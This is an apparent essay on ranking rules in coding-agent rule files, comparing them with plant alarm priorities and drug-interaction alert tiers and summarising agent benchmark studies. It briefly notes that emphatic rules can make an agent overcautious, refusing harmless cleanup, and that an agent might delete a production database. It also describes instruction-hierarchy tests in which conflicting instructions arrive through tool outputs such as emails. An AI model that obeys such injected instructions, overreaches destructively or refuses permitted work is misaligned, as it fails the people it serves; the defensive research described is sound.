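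A panel of experts in medicine and other fields then rated the interactions and, by consensus, recommended a set that software could safely make non-interruptive. In plant terms, these warnings would become alerts instead of alarms, so the prescriber could still see them but wouldn't have to answer them.

It was useful to start with the logs, which showed where a decision would prevent the most interruptions, and then have the panel judge whether that decision was safe. Frequency alone could not have settled the question of safety, because an alert may be common for good reason. But the panel's judgment was still expert opinion about pairs of drugs, and a pair that is harmless for most patients may harm one with failing kidneys.

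Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) describe a similar exercise at a single medical centre in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*. Their panel reviewed three months of interaction alerts against package inserts and other evidence, and lowered the severity ranking of 99 of the 201 most frequent. If about half of the most common alerts were ranked too high, the supplied severity rankings were a poor guide to which alerts warranted an interruption at that centre.

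### The same test for a rule

For an agent, most of the plant's questions reduce to two. Would the agent act differently without this rule? Would the difference matter?

A capable coding agent already chooses meaningful variable names, so a rule asking for them probably fails the first question. A rule requiring British spelling in code comments changes what the agent does, but on many projects nobody would care. "Keep security in mind" fails because, like acknowledging an alarm, it involves no action that a reviewer could check. The question about duplicates applies directly, since a project may already state a convention in its README or enforce it with a program. The question about time mostly doesn't apply, because the agent has the rule before it starts.

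Rejected rules can also be handled outside the specification. Background about the project can stay in a document that the agent opens when needed, and a code check can enforce some prohibitions.

The first question is harder to answer for an agent than for a boiler. Engineers can work out what a boiler does when the feedwater stops, but an author's guess about a model's default behavior may well be wrong, and the answer can change with the next model. Running the agent with and without the rule is a more reliable way to find out.

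### More cost, no clear gain in success

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for whole files. It used 138 new bug-fix and feature tasks, built from 12 Python projects whose developers had written a rule file, and the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, a standard set from popular projects without one. Four agents attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with a smaller GPT-5.1 model, and Qwen Code with an open model. Each agent worked without a rule file and with one that an agent had generated. On the 138 tasks, each also worked with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed all the tests.

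| Compared with no file | Change in tasks solved | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 points | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated file, 138 tasks | −2 points | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file, 138 tasks | +2.4 points | 0.21 | about +19% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the 19% cost increase as a maximum, but it looks like the average across the four agents. The costs they list for GPT-5.2 rise 42%, from $0.38 per task without a file to $0.54 with the developers' file.

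None of the changes in success is statistically significant. However, the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), so the content of a file seems to make some difference.

The rules in the files clearly changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when none did. With a file present, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. The project overviews in many files did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. The changes in behavior cost money without producing a clear gain in solved tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that developers include only instructions that the README lacks, such as unusual conventions.

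The tasks were all in Python, which models handle well. A file might help more with a language or toolchain that rarely appears in the model's training data.

### Curated rules, random rules and prohibitions

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the content of rules from the effect of having any rules. They tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks. They ran every task three times without rules and kept the 58 that the agent solved once or twice, because rules were unlikely to change the outcome of tasks it always or never solved. Including this screening, the study took more than 5,000 runs.

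Without rules, the agent solved 50.0% of the 58 tasks. It solved 63.8% with a hand-picked set of good rules, and the same share with three rule files drawn at random from public projects. Rules for the wrong kind of programming did slightly better than rules for the right kind (58.6% against 56.9%). Zhang and colleagues suggest that instructions make the model work more carefully, whatever they say.

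Another possible explanation is that random rules matched curated ones because neither had any effect. No single set of rules beat the baseline significantly, and the overall case that rules help rests on all seven sets scoring above it (p = 0.008 by a sign test). But the seven comparisons share one baseline, so if that baseline was low by chance, all seven sets would look good. In a second experiment on 58 tasks selected in the same way, the agent solved 60.3% without rules, averaged over three runs. The seven sets of rules averaged 59.6%, which is no improvement over this second baseline.

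The second experiment also varied the number of rules from zero to 50, and the success rate stayed between 59% and 67%. This is weak evidence against dilution, because Zhang and colleagues counted solved tasks rather than checking whether the agent followed each rule.

They started with 18 curated rules and removed one at a time, testing each change on 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules lowered performance by more than five percentage points, while removing any of four others raised it by more than five. The remaining 11 made little difference. The three useful rules were all prohibitions: do not refactor unrelated code, do not install new dependencies, and do not modify unrelated files. The four harmful rules were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style" and "handle edge cases".

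Each of the 35 tasks is worth 2.9 points, so a rule counted as useful or harmful if it changed the result by as few as two tasks. Only the rule against refactoring had a significant effect by itself. Success fell by 20 points without it (p = 0.016), but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result would not remain significant after correcting for the testing of 18 rules. The difference between prohibitions and instructions is also no longer significant when the threshold rises from five points (p = 0.029) to ten (p = 0.25). Runs with all 18 rules solved 65.7% of the tasks, while runs with no rules solved between 68.6% and 74.3% of the same tasks.

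Still, the pattern makes sense, because a prohibition matters only when the agent is about to do what it forbids, much as an alarm matters only when something has gone wrong. An instruction like "read the test files" adds work to every task. The benchmark may exaggerate the advantage of prohibitions, since it rewards small fixes and a rule against refactoring keeps fixes small. An author could reasonably question positive instructions more than prohibitions, but this evidence alone doesn't justify deleting a positive instruction.

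Zhang and colleagues also tested five pairs of rules. In one pair, a rule that lowered success by 17 points on its own did no net damage when combined with the second rule. In another, two rules that each helped slightly on their own did slight harm together. These results may be due to chance because there were so few tasks. If they are real, a test of a rule shows its effect only in the file used for the test.

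### The warning about slow tests

In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller comparison of agents given no project guidance, the full rule file always in context, or a set of topic pages to consult as needed. The study scored 288 runs by two agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, on 17 tasks from three Python projects. Both agents worked on 15 of those tasks.

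| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full file always loaded | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are well within chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect. By Khatri's calculation, it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point effect, and a reliable test for a 10-point effect would need roughly 120 to 200 tasks.

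Khatri's reading of the runs that nearly succeeded is more useful. In one, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that retried after a failure. No fact in the rule file would have corrected this, because the mistake was in the design, which a general guide to the project doesn't teach.

One rule did seem to change how the agent worked. The opshin project's file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code launched the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without guidance. With the file loaded, it did so 2.44 times, and the average run was about ten minutes shorter. It solved no more tasks, so a study that counted only solved tasks would have missed the benefit. Khatri found the pattern after the fact, in a handful of tasks, so it needs to be replicated. Still, the warning is an example of what a justified rule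 should do. It told the agent something it couldn't easily have known, and the agent then acted differently and saved time.

Khatri also found that six of the 15 shared tasks were of intermediate difficulty for one agent but not for the other, so a rule that makes no difference when tested on one agent may still help another.

### Rules for rare events

Someone who writes safety rules could object that all three studies measured the wrong thing. A rule against deleting a production database is meant to prevent damage, not to help the agent fix more bugs, and tests that check only the finished code would not detect a violation. Gloaguen and colleagues leave security to future work.

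The objection is right, and the problem is worse when the failure is rare. Suppose an agent without the rule would delete the database in one session out of 1,000. A trial of 138 sessions would have only a 13% chance of including a deletion. If none occurred, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence. A trial would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including at least one deletion.

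A rule that rarely prevents a mistake could still be worth having. If restoring a deleted database takes 40 hours, a rule that prevents one deletion in 1,000 sessions saves an average of 2.4 minutes per session. That is more than the 2-minute average from a rule that saves ten minutes in every fifth session.

Plants do not consider how often a condition occurs when deciding whether an alarm is justified. Emerson advises teams to accept that the alarm can happen and go through the questions, deleting it on grounds of probability only if it is impossible. It also advises them to consider only the direct consequence and assume that other equipment and procedures work as they should. Otherwise, a long enough chain of supposed failures could make almost any alarm critical.

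This restraint is at least as necessary for agents, since authors can easily imagine a disaster that any rule might prevent. An author who wants a rule for a rare event should be able to name the harmful action, the direct damage and what the agent should do instead. But the plant practice of disregarding probability only partly applies to agents, because a rule, unlike an alarm, is present in every session. The author has to weigh the rule's small daily burden against a large benefit that rarely occurs.

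Rare situations are also easier to reproduce with an agent than with a boiler. An author can set up a disposable database, give the agent a task that encourages it to delete the data, and run the task many times with and without the rule. This tests whether the rule works when it applies, but not how often it will apply.

### How many failures should come first

People propose most rules after the agent makes a mistake, to prevent it from happening again. The mistake may reflect a real gap in the file, or it may be a fluke that would not have recurred. Liu and colleagues work out how many such failures to wait for before adding a rule.

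Records of past sessions show whether the agent followed the rules it had, but they reveal a missing rule only when something goes wrong for lack of it. In this model, each such occasion is a sighting of a gap. In any session, a reviewer sights a real gap with probability $\pi$ and a given spurious one with a smaller probability $\varepsilon$. The specification's author adds a rule once $k$ sightings of the same gap fall within $W$ sessions.

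A low $k$ admits more useless rules, and a high $k$ leaves the agent without a useful one for longer. Suppose there are $N$ spurious candidates, each costing $c_F$ if it gets in, and every session without the real rule costs $c_D$. Over $T$ sessions the expected loss is

$$L(k)=c_F N\,F_k+c_D D_k,$$

where $F_k$ is the chance that a given spurious candidate gets in and $D_k$ is the average number of sessions before the real one does. To find the best $k$, compare the cost of waiting for one more sighting with the cost of the false rules that one sighting would let in:

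$$\omega=\frac{c_D/\pi}{c_F N\varepsilon T}.$$

Liu and colleagues prove that two sightings give the lowest loss when

$$\varepsilon W<\omega<1-\frac{\varepsilon T}{2}-\varepsilon W,$$

provided that sightings of a real gap come often enough for two to fall almost always within the same window. Below the lower limit, waiting is so cheap that a third sighting may be worth having. Above the upper one, waiting costs so much that the author may do better to act on the first.

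Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer sees the real gap in one session out of ten and each of ten spurious gaps in one session out of 1,000. The window is 50 sessions, the period is 500 sessions, and a false rule wastes ten minutes in total. Requiring two sightings is then best if $\omega$ is between 0.05 and 0.70. The table gives the approximate expected loss in minutes.

| Cost per session without the rule | $\omega$ | One sighting | Two | Three |
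|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 0.02 | 40 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 minute | 0.2 | 49 | 22 | 31 |
| 5 minutes | 1.0 | 89 | 103 | 153 |

For a moderate nuisance, then, it makes sense to wait for a second failure before writing a rule. In this example, waiting prevents nearly all the false rules and delays the real one by about ten sessions. This result assumes that failures are independent. Two failures on the same task in one afternoon are not independent, so the second failure should come from a different piece of work.

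The habit works badly for rare disasters. The full version of the condition can hold only if a second sighting of a real gap is more likely than not to occur within the window. If the agent deletes a database in one session out of 1,000, the chance of a second deletion within the 50-session window is about 5%. The author would wait about 22,000 sessions on average for two deletions that close together, and the agent would have deleted a database about 22 times by then. The author has to add a rule against such an action before the first sighting, based on the damage it would prevent, as is done with alarms that come from a hazard review.

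## Ranking rules by consequence and time to respond

The rationalization team gives each alarm a priority in advance so that the operator can decide more quickly which to deal with first when several sound at once. VanCamp describes priority as a tie-breaker for alarm peaks, so it matters most during an alarm flood and hardly at all on a quiet shift.

### The priority grid

According to VanCamp, the most common way to set an alarm's priority is to combine the severity of the consequence if nobody acts with the time the operator has to act. The team looks up both in a grid, which the site fixes beforehand so that similar alarms get similar priorities. The grid below is an invented example.

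| Consequence if nobody acts | More than 30 minutes to act | 10 to 30 minutes | Under 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: some product falls below standard | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious: equipment damage | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: injury or toxic release | Medium | High | High |

Suppose the steam supply is too cool, and a batch of product will fall below standard in about an hour. The consequence is minor and the operator has plenty of time, so the alarm gets a low priority. An alarm for low water in the steam generator gets a medium priority because low water would damage the generator's tubes in 15 minutes. An alarm for rising pressure in another vessel gets a high priority because the pressure will open a relief valve and release toxic gas in six minutes unless the operator shuts off the feed.

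The grid ranks alarms in the order the operator should attend to them, which isn't always their order of importance. A toxic release two hours away gets only medium priority, because the operator can deal with the rising pressure first and still prevent the release.

Some conditions are handled outside the grid. Guy (2016), in *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods*, describes a company that reassesses its plant's design when a consequence is worse than the grid allows for, or when the operator could not respond in time. A higher priority would not help in either case. The company also keeps a separate critical class for confirmed fires and gas leaks, and for alarms that its safety systems rely on a person to answer.

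VanCamp lists several ways priorities go wrong. Some sites never rank their alarms and keep the default values. Others use priority to show what an alarm is about, such as safety or product quality, so operators can't use it to decide what to do first. Teams also rank alarms by the long chains of supposed failures that Emerson warns against, instead of by the direct consequence.

### Why the top class should stay small

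Plants commonly aim for about 80% low-priority alarms, 15% medium and 5% high. If a site has a fourth class above high, the ISA-18.2 target for that class is under 1%. VanCamp attributes the 80/15/5 split to conventional wisdom and cites no experiment. In VanCamp's sample performance report, a plant should act if high-priority alarms exceed 15% of the total or low-priority ones fall below 50%.

The reason for keeping the top class small matters more than the exact percentages. If 5% of the alarms in a flood of 20 are high priority, there is only one, and the operator knows where to start. At 30%, there are six, and the label doesn't help the operator choose among them. A small class can also get special treatment. The company with the separate critical class trains its operators specifically on the alarms that its safety systems depend on, which would be impractical for hundreds of them.

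Guy's undergraduate dissertation found that one site was far from these targets. Guy analysed 92 days of alarm records from early 2016 and averaged the daily share of alarms at each priority.

| | Target | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 36.9% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| Low | 80% | 54.6% | 63.0% | 52.5% |

Guy summarizes this as five to six times the recommended share of high-priority alarms, though February's share was more than seven times the recommended one. The totals include some log entries that operators never saw, so high-priority alarms made up a slightly larger share of what they did see.

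Guy concludes that the site tended to assign high priorities too readily. That may be right, but the records show how often alarms sounded, not how many alarms the engineers had put in each class. Four alarms produced 74% of the 32,033 entries. If one or two of them were repeating high-priority alarms, they could account for much of the excess, and the solution would be to repair a sensor. The target also applies to the alarms that operators receive, so a plant could follow its grid perfectly and still miss the target because of a faulty instrument.

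### How drug references grade severity

Hospitals usually take their rankings from a drug reference, a database that lists interacting drugs and grades each interaction. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compares the grades in a British, a French and an American reference. In the British National Formulary, an interaction is severe if it may threaten life or do permanent harm, moderate if it could cause considerable distress or partly incapacitate the patient, and mild if it is unlikely to cause concern. Micromedex, the American reference and the only commercial one, has four main grades: contraindicated, major, moderate and minor. The French medicines agency words its grades as advice, from "contraindicated" down to "take into consideration".

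The British grades rate what could happen to the patient, while the French ones rate how cautious the prescriber should be. An interaction that could kill but is easy to prevent with a blood test might therefore rank high on the British scale and in the middle of the French one.

The references also differ in which interactions they list. Together they list 121,351 drug pairs, of which 78% appear in only one reference and 5.7% in all three. This is partly because they cover different drugs, but even among pairs of drugs that all three cover, only 15.6% appear in every list. Interactions graded critical were more likely to appear in more than one reference.

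Commercial databases show a similar spread. Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions*, counted 1.6 million pairs of drug products in First DataBank, 4.5 million in Micromedex and 4.8 million in Multum. Together, the three contained 8.6 million distinct pairs, so at least seven in ten pairs must have been in only one database.

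Even when databases list the same drug pair, they may grade it differently. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared how three databases graded the same 107 pairs.

| Grade | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 65 | 17 | 24 |
| Moderate | 39 | 76 | 78 |
| Mild | 3 | 14 | 5 |

A hospital that interrupts prescribers for every major interaction would do so for 65 of these pairs with Micromedex and 17 with Lexicomp. Its choice of supplier would affect its alert load more than most decisions its pharmacists could make. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* reported a wider gap. The reference Stockley's rated 37.4% of the interactions it found as severe, compared with 0.9% for MediQ, although the two had found different sets of interactions.

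Disagreement over the criteria helps explain these results. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, reviewed 20 years of literature and found no consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. Their expert panel settled on five criteria for judging an interaction: severity, probability, what the clinician would have to do about it, the patient's characteristics, and the strength of the evidence. The panelists considered the likelihood of harm just as important as its severity, but said it was harder to determine without knowing the patient.

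### Fifteen combinations to avoid

An earlier paper from the same project tried to define at least the top class. For *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2012) convened a panel of database suppliers, hospital software makers, developers from academic medical centres, and representatives of agencies that regulate medication use. The panel began with 31 interactions that looked high-risk. For each, it considered the consequence, the grades in existing databases, the evidence that the interaction occurs, the factors that predispose a patient to it, and whether the prescriber could monitor the patient or choose another drug. It approved 15, agreeing that patients should not take the interacting drugs together.

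| Drug or class | Should not be combined with |
|---|---|
| MAO inhibitors (older antidepressants) | Amphetamines, SSRI antidepressants, tricyclic antidepressants, narcotic painkillers, triptans for migraine |
| Tranylcypromine (an antidepressant) | Procarbazine (a cancer drug) |
| Drugs that block the liver enzyme CYP3A4 | Statins, ergot drugs, irinotecan (a cancer drug, with strong blockers only) |
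| Drugs that block the liver enzyme CYP1A2 | Ramelteon (for sleep), tizanidine (a muscle relaxant) |
| Drugs that strongly increase CYP3A4 activity | Protease inhibitors (for HIV) |
| Proton pump inhibitors (for stomach acid) | Atazanavir (for HIV) |
| Azathioprine or mercaptopurine (which suppress the immune system) | Febuxostat (for gout) |
| Drugs that prolong the QT interval, a measure of heart rhythm | Other drugs that prolong it |

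The panel's list is a minimum for the top class because it leaves out interactions whose severity depends on the patient's condition or the timing of the doses. The panel did not claim that the list was complete.

Hospitals still had to decide which individual drugs each entry covered. *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions* (Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues, 2018) counts 742 drug combinations in the 15 entries, while *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* gives 360 pairs for the same list. Cornu and colleagues compared five prescribing systems in four countries. The two American systems had warnings for all 15 entries, the British and Korean systems had warnings for 11, and the Belgian system had nine switched on.

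Grades also varied within an entry and over time. Quinidine with methadone and quinidine with chloroquine both belong to the heart-rhythm entry, but in the Belgian system's database the first was graded contraindicated and the second was four levels lower. In one American system, simvastatin with ketoconazole rose from the lowest of three levels to the highest between 2009 and 2011.

Prescribers overrode between 56.7% and 83.3% of the high-priority alerts that could be overridden. In four of the five systems, statins combined with CYP3A4 blockers accounted for 71% to 96% of those overrides. Perhaps this entry covered too many combinations, some more dangerous than others, and prescribers learned which ones mattered. The study did not check whether the overrides were appropriate, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but the results suggest that a short list can still be too broad if each entry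 covers a whole class. A rule file with "Follow all security rules" as its top entry would have the same weakness.

### From response time to time to undo

The severity axis of the plant grid needs little change for an agent, because the author can ask what direct damage would follow if the agent broke the rule. The time axis has to measure instead how long a person has to notice the agent's mistake and undo it before the damage is done.

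| Damage if the agent breaks the rule | A reviewer catches it before it takes effect | Someone notices and reverses it in time | The harm is done before anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a few minutes of tidying | Low | Low | Low |
| Serious: days of work or angry customers | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe: loss of vital data, or a leak of private records | Medium | High | High |

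A rule about the format of commit messages, the short notes that describe each change to the code, ranks low regardless of how much time there is to respond to a violation. A rule against publishing customer records ranks high, because others may copy the records before anyone takes them down.

A rule about rounding invoices is harder to rank. A programmer could correct the code in ten minutes, but if nobody notices the mistake until the end of the month, hundreds of customers will already have paid the wrong amount. The author has to add the time it takes to notice a mistake to the time it takes to fix it, and noticing often takes much longer. If the project adds an automatic test that compares new invoices with known totals, the same mistake never reaches a customer, and the rule's priority drops from high to low.

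The rank of a rule therefore depends on the project's backups, tests and reviews as well as the rule's wording. An author who copies a rule file from another project also copies its ranks, much as a hospital that buys a database adopts its grades. An agent that runs overnight unsupervised also needs different ranks from one that shows each change to a programmer, because nobody is there to notice its mistakes.

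### What a rule is worth

The grid shows how bad a violation would be. It doesn't show whether a written rule would prevent one. For that, the author needs an estimate of the rule's worth, which is the chance that the rule applies, times the reduction in violations that it brings, times the loss from a violation:

$$V_i = p_i\,(b_i-a_i)\,L_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that rule $i$ applies in a session. When it applies, the agent breaks it with probability $b_i$ if the specification omits the rule and $a_i$ if the specification includes it. $L_i$ is the average loss from a violation, accounting for the chance that someone reverses it in time.

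This resembles the value that Liu and colleagues give each instruction in their model of a whole file, but it subtracts the good behaviour the agent would have shown anyway. If an agent would never commit a password to a public repository, $b_i$ is zero and a rule against it is worth nothing, however serious the leak would be. If the agent commits passwords just as often with the rule as without it, $b_i$ and $a_i$ are equal and the rule is again worth nothing. In that case the project still needs a safeguard outside the text, such as a code check.

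An author should therefore keep the two rankings separate. A severe and irreversible violation justifies strong protection even if the written rule against it is worth little. A rule about running the right test command may be worth a lot because it applies in every session and the agent would otherwise guess wrong, even though each wrong guess wastes only a minute. Marking this rule "critical" because it is useful would confuse the two rankings.

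The formula also counts probability. A plant can leave probability out of its grid because the operator sees an alarm's priority only when the alarm sounds. Phansalkar's panel gave probability equal weight because it was choosing which warnings to build into prescribing software. An author deciding which rules to load into every session faces a choice more like the panel's.

All of these quantities are rough, and an author might easily misjudge the loss from a rare accident by a factor of ten. Such estimates are too imprecise to rank 40 rules from first to last. Two rules in different classes of a three-level grid are more likely to actually differ than two rules at different places in that ranking.

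### Whose instruction prevails

AI developers already rank instructions, but mostly by who gave them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives each instruction one of five levels of authority. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* lists them.

| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | Fundamental rules that nobody can override |
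| System | Rules that OpenAI sets through system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from customers who build products on the model |
| User | Instructions from the person using the product |
| Guideline | Defaults that the context can override without an explicit request |

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Under OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should generally agree to write a harsh, joking "roast" if a user asks for one, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse. But it should refuse to help a user build a bomb, because the safety rule outranks the user's request.

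The five levels of authority determine whose instruction prevails, but not how much a violation would matter. A developer's rule about headings outranks a user's request to leave them out, even though either choice does little harm. The levels also can't rank rules that come from the same source. If a team writes 40 rules into one AGENTS.md, all 40 have the same authority, so the levels don't help an agent choose between two that conflict. Besides an order of authority for conflicts between people, a specification needs to rank rules by consequence so that an agent can resolve conflicts within one person's instructions.

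The two orders coincide at the top of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes a relatively small set of rules, mostly prohibitions, that users and developers cannot override, and a larger set of defaults. Anthropic's constitution has a similar structure, with a short list of hard constraints and a much longer explanation of the values and reasons that should guide Claude's judgment in other cases.

There is a good case for explaining rules instead of ranking a long list of them. An author who ranks forty rules has to be right about which rule matters more in each of 780 pairs, whatever the circumstances. A reason can cover cases the author never considered. Suppose a rule forbids editing a generated file and explains that the next build will overwrite any changes. The agent can work out that it should edit the template instead. If the project has stopped generating the file, the agent can also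 see that the rule no longer serves its purpose. The agent couldn't infer either of these things from a label such as "priority 2".

Explanations have drawbacks too. They lengthen the file, and testing whether an agent used good judgment is harder than testing whether it obeyed a prohibition. A malicious user can also invent a reason why the present case is an exception. That risk matters most when a mistake would be severe and irreversible, which is a reason to keep a few fixed rules for such cases and rely on explanation for the rest.

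### Tests of stated priorities

A ranking is useful only if the model acts on it. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested whether models follow a ranking by authority, using 32 configurations of language models and 2,323 scenarios in which instructions conflict. In some, a user challenges a rule in the system prompt, for instance by asking for "a couple of examples" when the system prompt forbids the word "example". In others, the user gives the model a task and a conflicting instruction arrives in a tool's output, such as an email the model has to summarize. The model passes if it follows the instruction with more authority.

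Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases on average, and the user's instructions against the tool in 69.6%. Models that did well on the first comparison did not always do well on the second. Several models resisted unauthorized actions, such as an unwanted tool call, better than instructions to change the language or the facts of a reply. The best models nearly always respected the order of authority, but an author should test the particular model rather than assume it will too.

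*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found different kinds of behaviour among eight models when system prompt and user instructions conflicted. Some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that usually followed the user, the researchers could predict from internal activity which instruction the model would follow. Altering that activity raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. This suggests that a model can carry information about a conflict and still resolve it the wrong way, though the intervention was tested on only one model and four conflicts over matters such as formatting and style.

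Developers can also train models to respect an order of authority. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which another model rewrites half of the user prompts so that they conflict with the system prompt. To earn its reward, the model in training has to reason about how the two prompts relate. Someone writing a rule file can't train the model, so they have to rely on whatever order it has already learned.

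None of these experiments tested rules ranked by consequence. They show whether a model prefers one source of instructions to another, but an author also needs to know whether it would break a low-priority rule to keep a high-priority one from the same file. A test would need pairs of rules that the agent can't follow together, with the priority labels swapped in half of the runs. If the agent kept the same rule whichever label it carried, the labels would have had no effect.

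### Capitals and other emphasis

Many authors show priority with "NEVER", "CRITICAL" or a whole sentence in capitals, as in the section on tests that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce. This invites the same inflation that Guy suspected at the plant. Capitals take no effort, and each author has a reason to emphasize the rule that the agent has just broken, but nobody has as much reason to remove emphasis from an older rule. After a year, a third of the file may be marked critical, and the label no longer distinguishes a rule about leaked passwords from one about missing tests.

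The closest controlled evidence on stronger wording comes from McCauley and colleagues. For conflicts with users, they compared a plain version of each rule with a stronger one that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule. For conflicts with tools, the stronger versions warned the model not to trust what tools return. The stronger wording improved compliance for some models but not others, and the benefit also depended on how the conflicting instruction reached the model. The stronger versions added instructions about what to ignore or distrust, so they don't show what capitals alone would do.

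Emphasis could also make an agent too cautious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts affect a model's general tendency to respond in a certain way more than its ability to tell one kind of case from another. If emphasis works in the same way, "NEVER delete files" might prevent a few harmful deletions but also stop the agent from removing temporary files that it created itself. An author who counted only violations would see an improvement without noticing that the agent had stopped removing those files.

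The same study includes several ways of stating a priority. A vague version is "respect the instruction hierarchy". An explicit version lists the order, and a third adds what to do if the model can't resolve the conflict, such as asking for clarification. An author can write a rule about consequences in the same way: "If you cannot finish the migration without deleting customer records, leave it unfinished and report why." The rule specifies which goal to give up and what to do next, and it doesn't need capital letters for emphasis.

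If an author still wants a top label, the plant percentages can serve as a rough limit. In a file of 40 rules, 5% is two rules and 15% is six. The percentages have no special authority here, because they describe alarms that sound, not entries in a list. But a fixed limit is useful because anyone who wants to mark a third rule as critical has to say which of the other two matters less.

An author can also test whether the label changes the agent's behavior by running the same tasks with the rule in capitals and in ordinary type. The test should count violations of that rule, violations of the other rules, and refusals of harmless requests.

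## Choosing between advice, a request for approval and a block

Labeling a warning "critical" changes little unless the software also delivers it differently. Prescribing software has three main ways to deliver a warning: a passive note the prescriber can ignore, an interruptive alert they must answer, or a hard stop that blocks the order.

### Three levels in Boston

Partners HealthCare, a network of hospitals and clinics in Boston, began using all three levels of alert in 2001. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) describes what the prescriber sees at each level and counts the interaction alerts in 31 adult primary-care practices over a year starting in February 2004.

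| Level | Interaction | What the prescriber has to do | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-threatening, never to be combined | Stop one of the two drugs before continuing | 0.4% |
| 2 | Lower potential for harm | Stop one of the drugs or give a reason for keeping both | 22.7% |
| 3 | Less hazardous still | Nothing: the warning appears on the prescribing screen | 76.9% |

These shares are close to the plant targets of 80% low-priority alarms and under 1% in a special top class. Only 73 of the 16,603 alerts were hard stops, and there were 1,510 clinicians, so most clinicians never saw one that year.

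Clinicians accepted 46% of the Level 2 alerts, meaning they stopped one of the drugs. The acceptance rate was 91% for two migraine drugs of the same class and 28% for an antifungal with a transplant drug. Paterno did not measure whether the Level 3 notes changed anything. That gap is unfortunate for work on agents, because a passive note is the form of delivery closest to a written rule.

Requiring prescribers to give a reason doesn't guarantee that they have thought of one. For one pair of drugs, clinicians chose "Will adjust dose as recommended" 27 times, but when Paterno reproduced that alert with a simulated patient, it contained no recommended dose. At six Veterans Affairs medical centres, more than half of the responses to critical interaction alerts gave no reason, even though the software was supposed to require one.

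*Computerized prescribing alerts can be designed to be widely accepted*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes an earlier study from the same network by Shah, Seger and colleagues (2006). Over six months, the software in 31 practices generated 18,115 drug alerts, but only the 5,182 (29%) rated critical or high-severity interrupted clinicians. Clinicians accepted 67% of these. This is higher than Paterno's 46%, probably in part because Shah and colleagues also included warnings about illnesses, laboratory results and pregnancy.

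The study had no comparison group, so the 67% looks good only next to rates that other researchers had published for other systems. The clinicians' reasons for overriding are more informative. In 42% of cases, the clinician was switching the patient from one drug to the other and so didn't need a warning about taking both for years. In 21%, the patient was already on long-term treatment with both.

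### A tiered hospital and an untiered one

*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that checked inpatient orders against the same interaction service. One used the three levels. The other interrupted prescribers in the same way for every interaction and let them override any alert. Paterno names the tiered hospital as Massachusetts General and the untiered one as Brigham and Women's in her plan for the study.

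| | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, all | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate reflects the software's design more than prescribers' choices, because they had no way to keep both drugs. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence, since prescribers at both hospitals could override them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide about these results, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because its prescribers were interrupted less and so were less fatigued.

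The comparison can't establish that, because the hospitals may have differed in their patients, their specialties or how they trained junior doctors, and Paterno and colleagues had no data from before the tiered hospital adopted its levels. The tiered system also differed in several ways at once: it interrupted less often, blocked the worst combinations and made the levels look different. And the researchers counted a changed order as a success whether or not the patient was better off. Even at the untiered hospital, prescribers accepted the most severe alerts more than three times as often as the moderate ones, so they must have been reading some of them.

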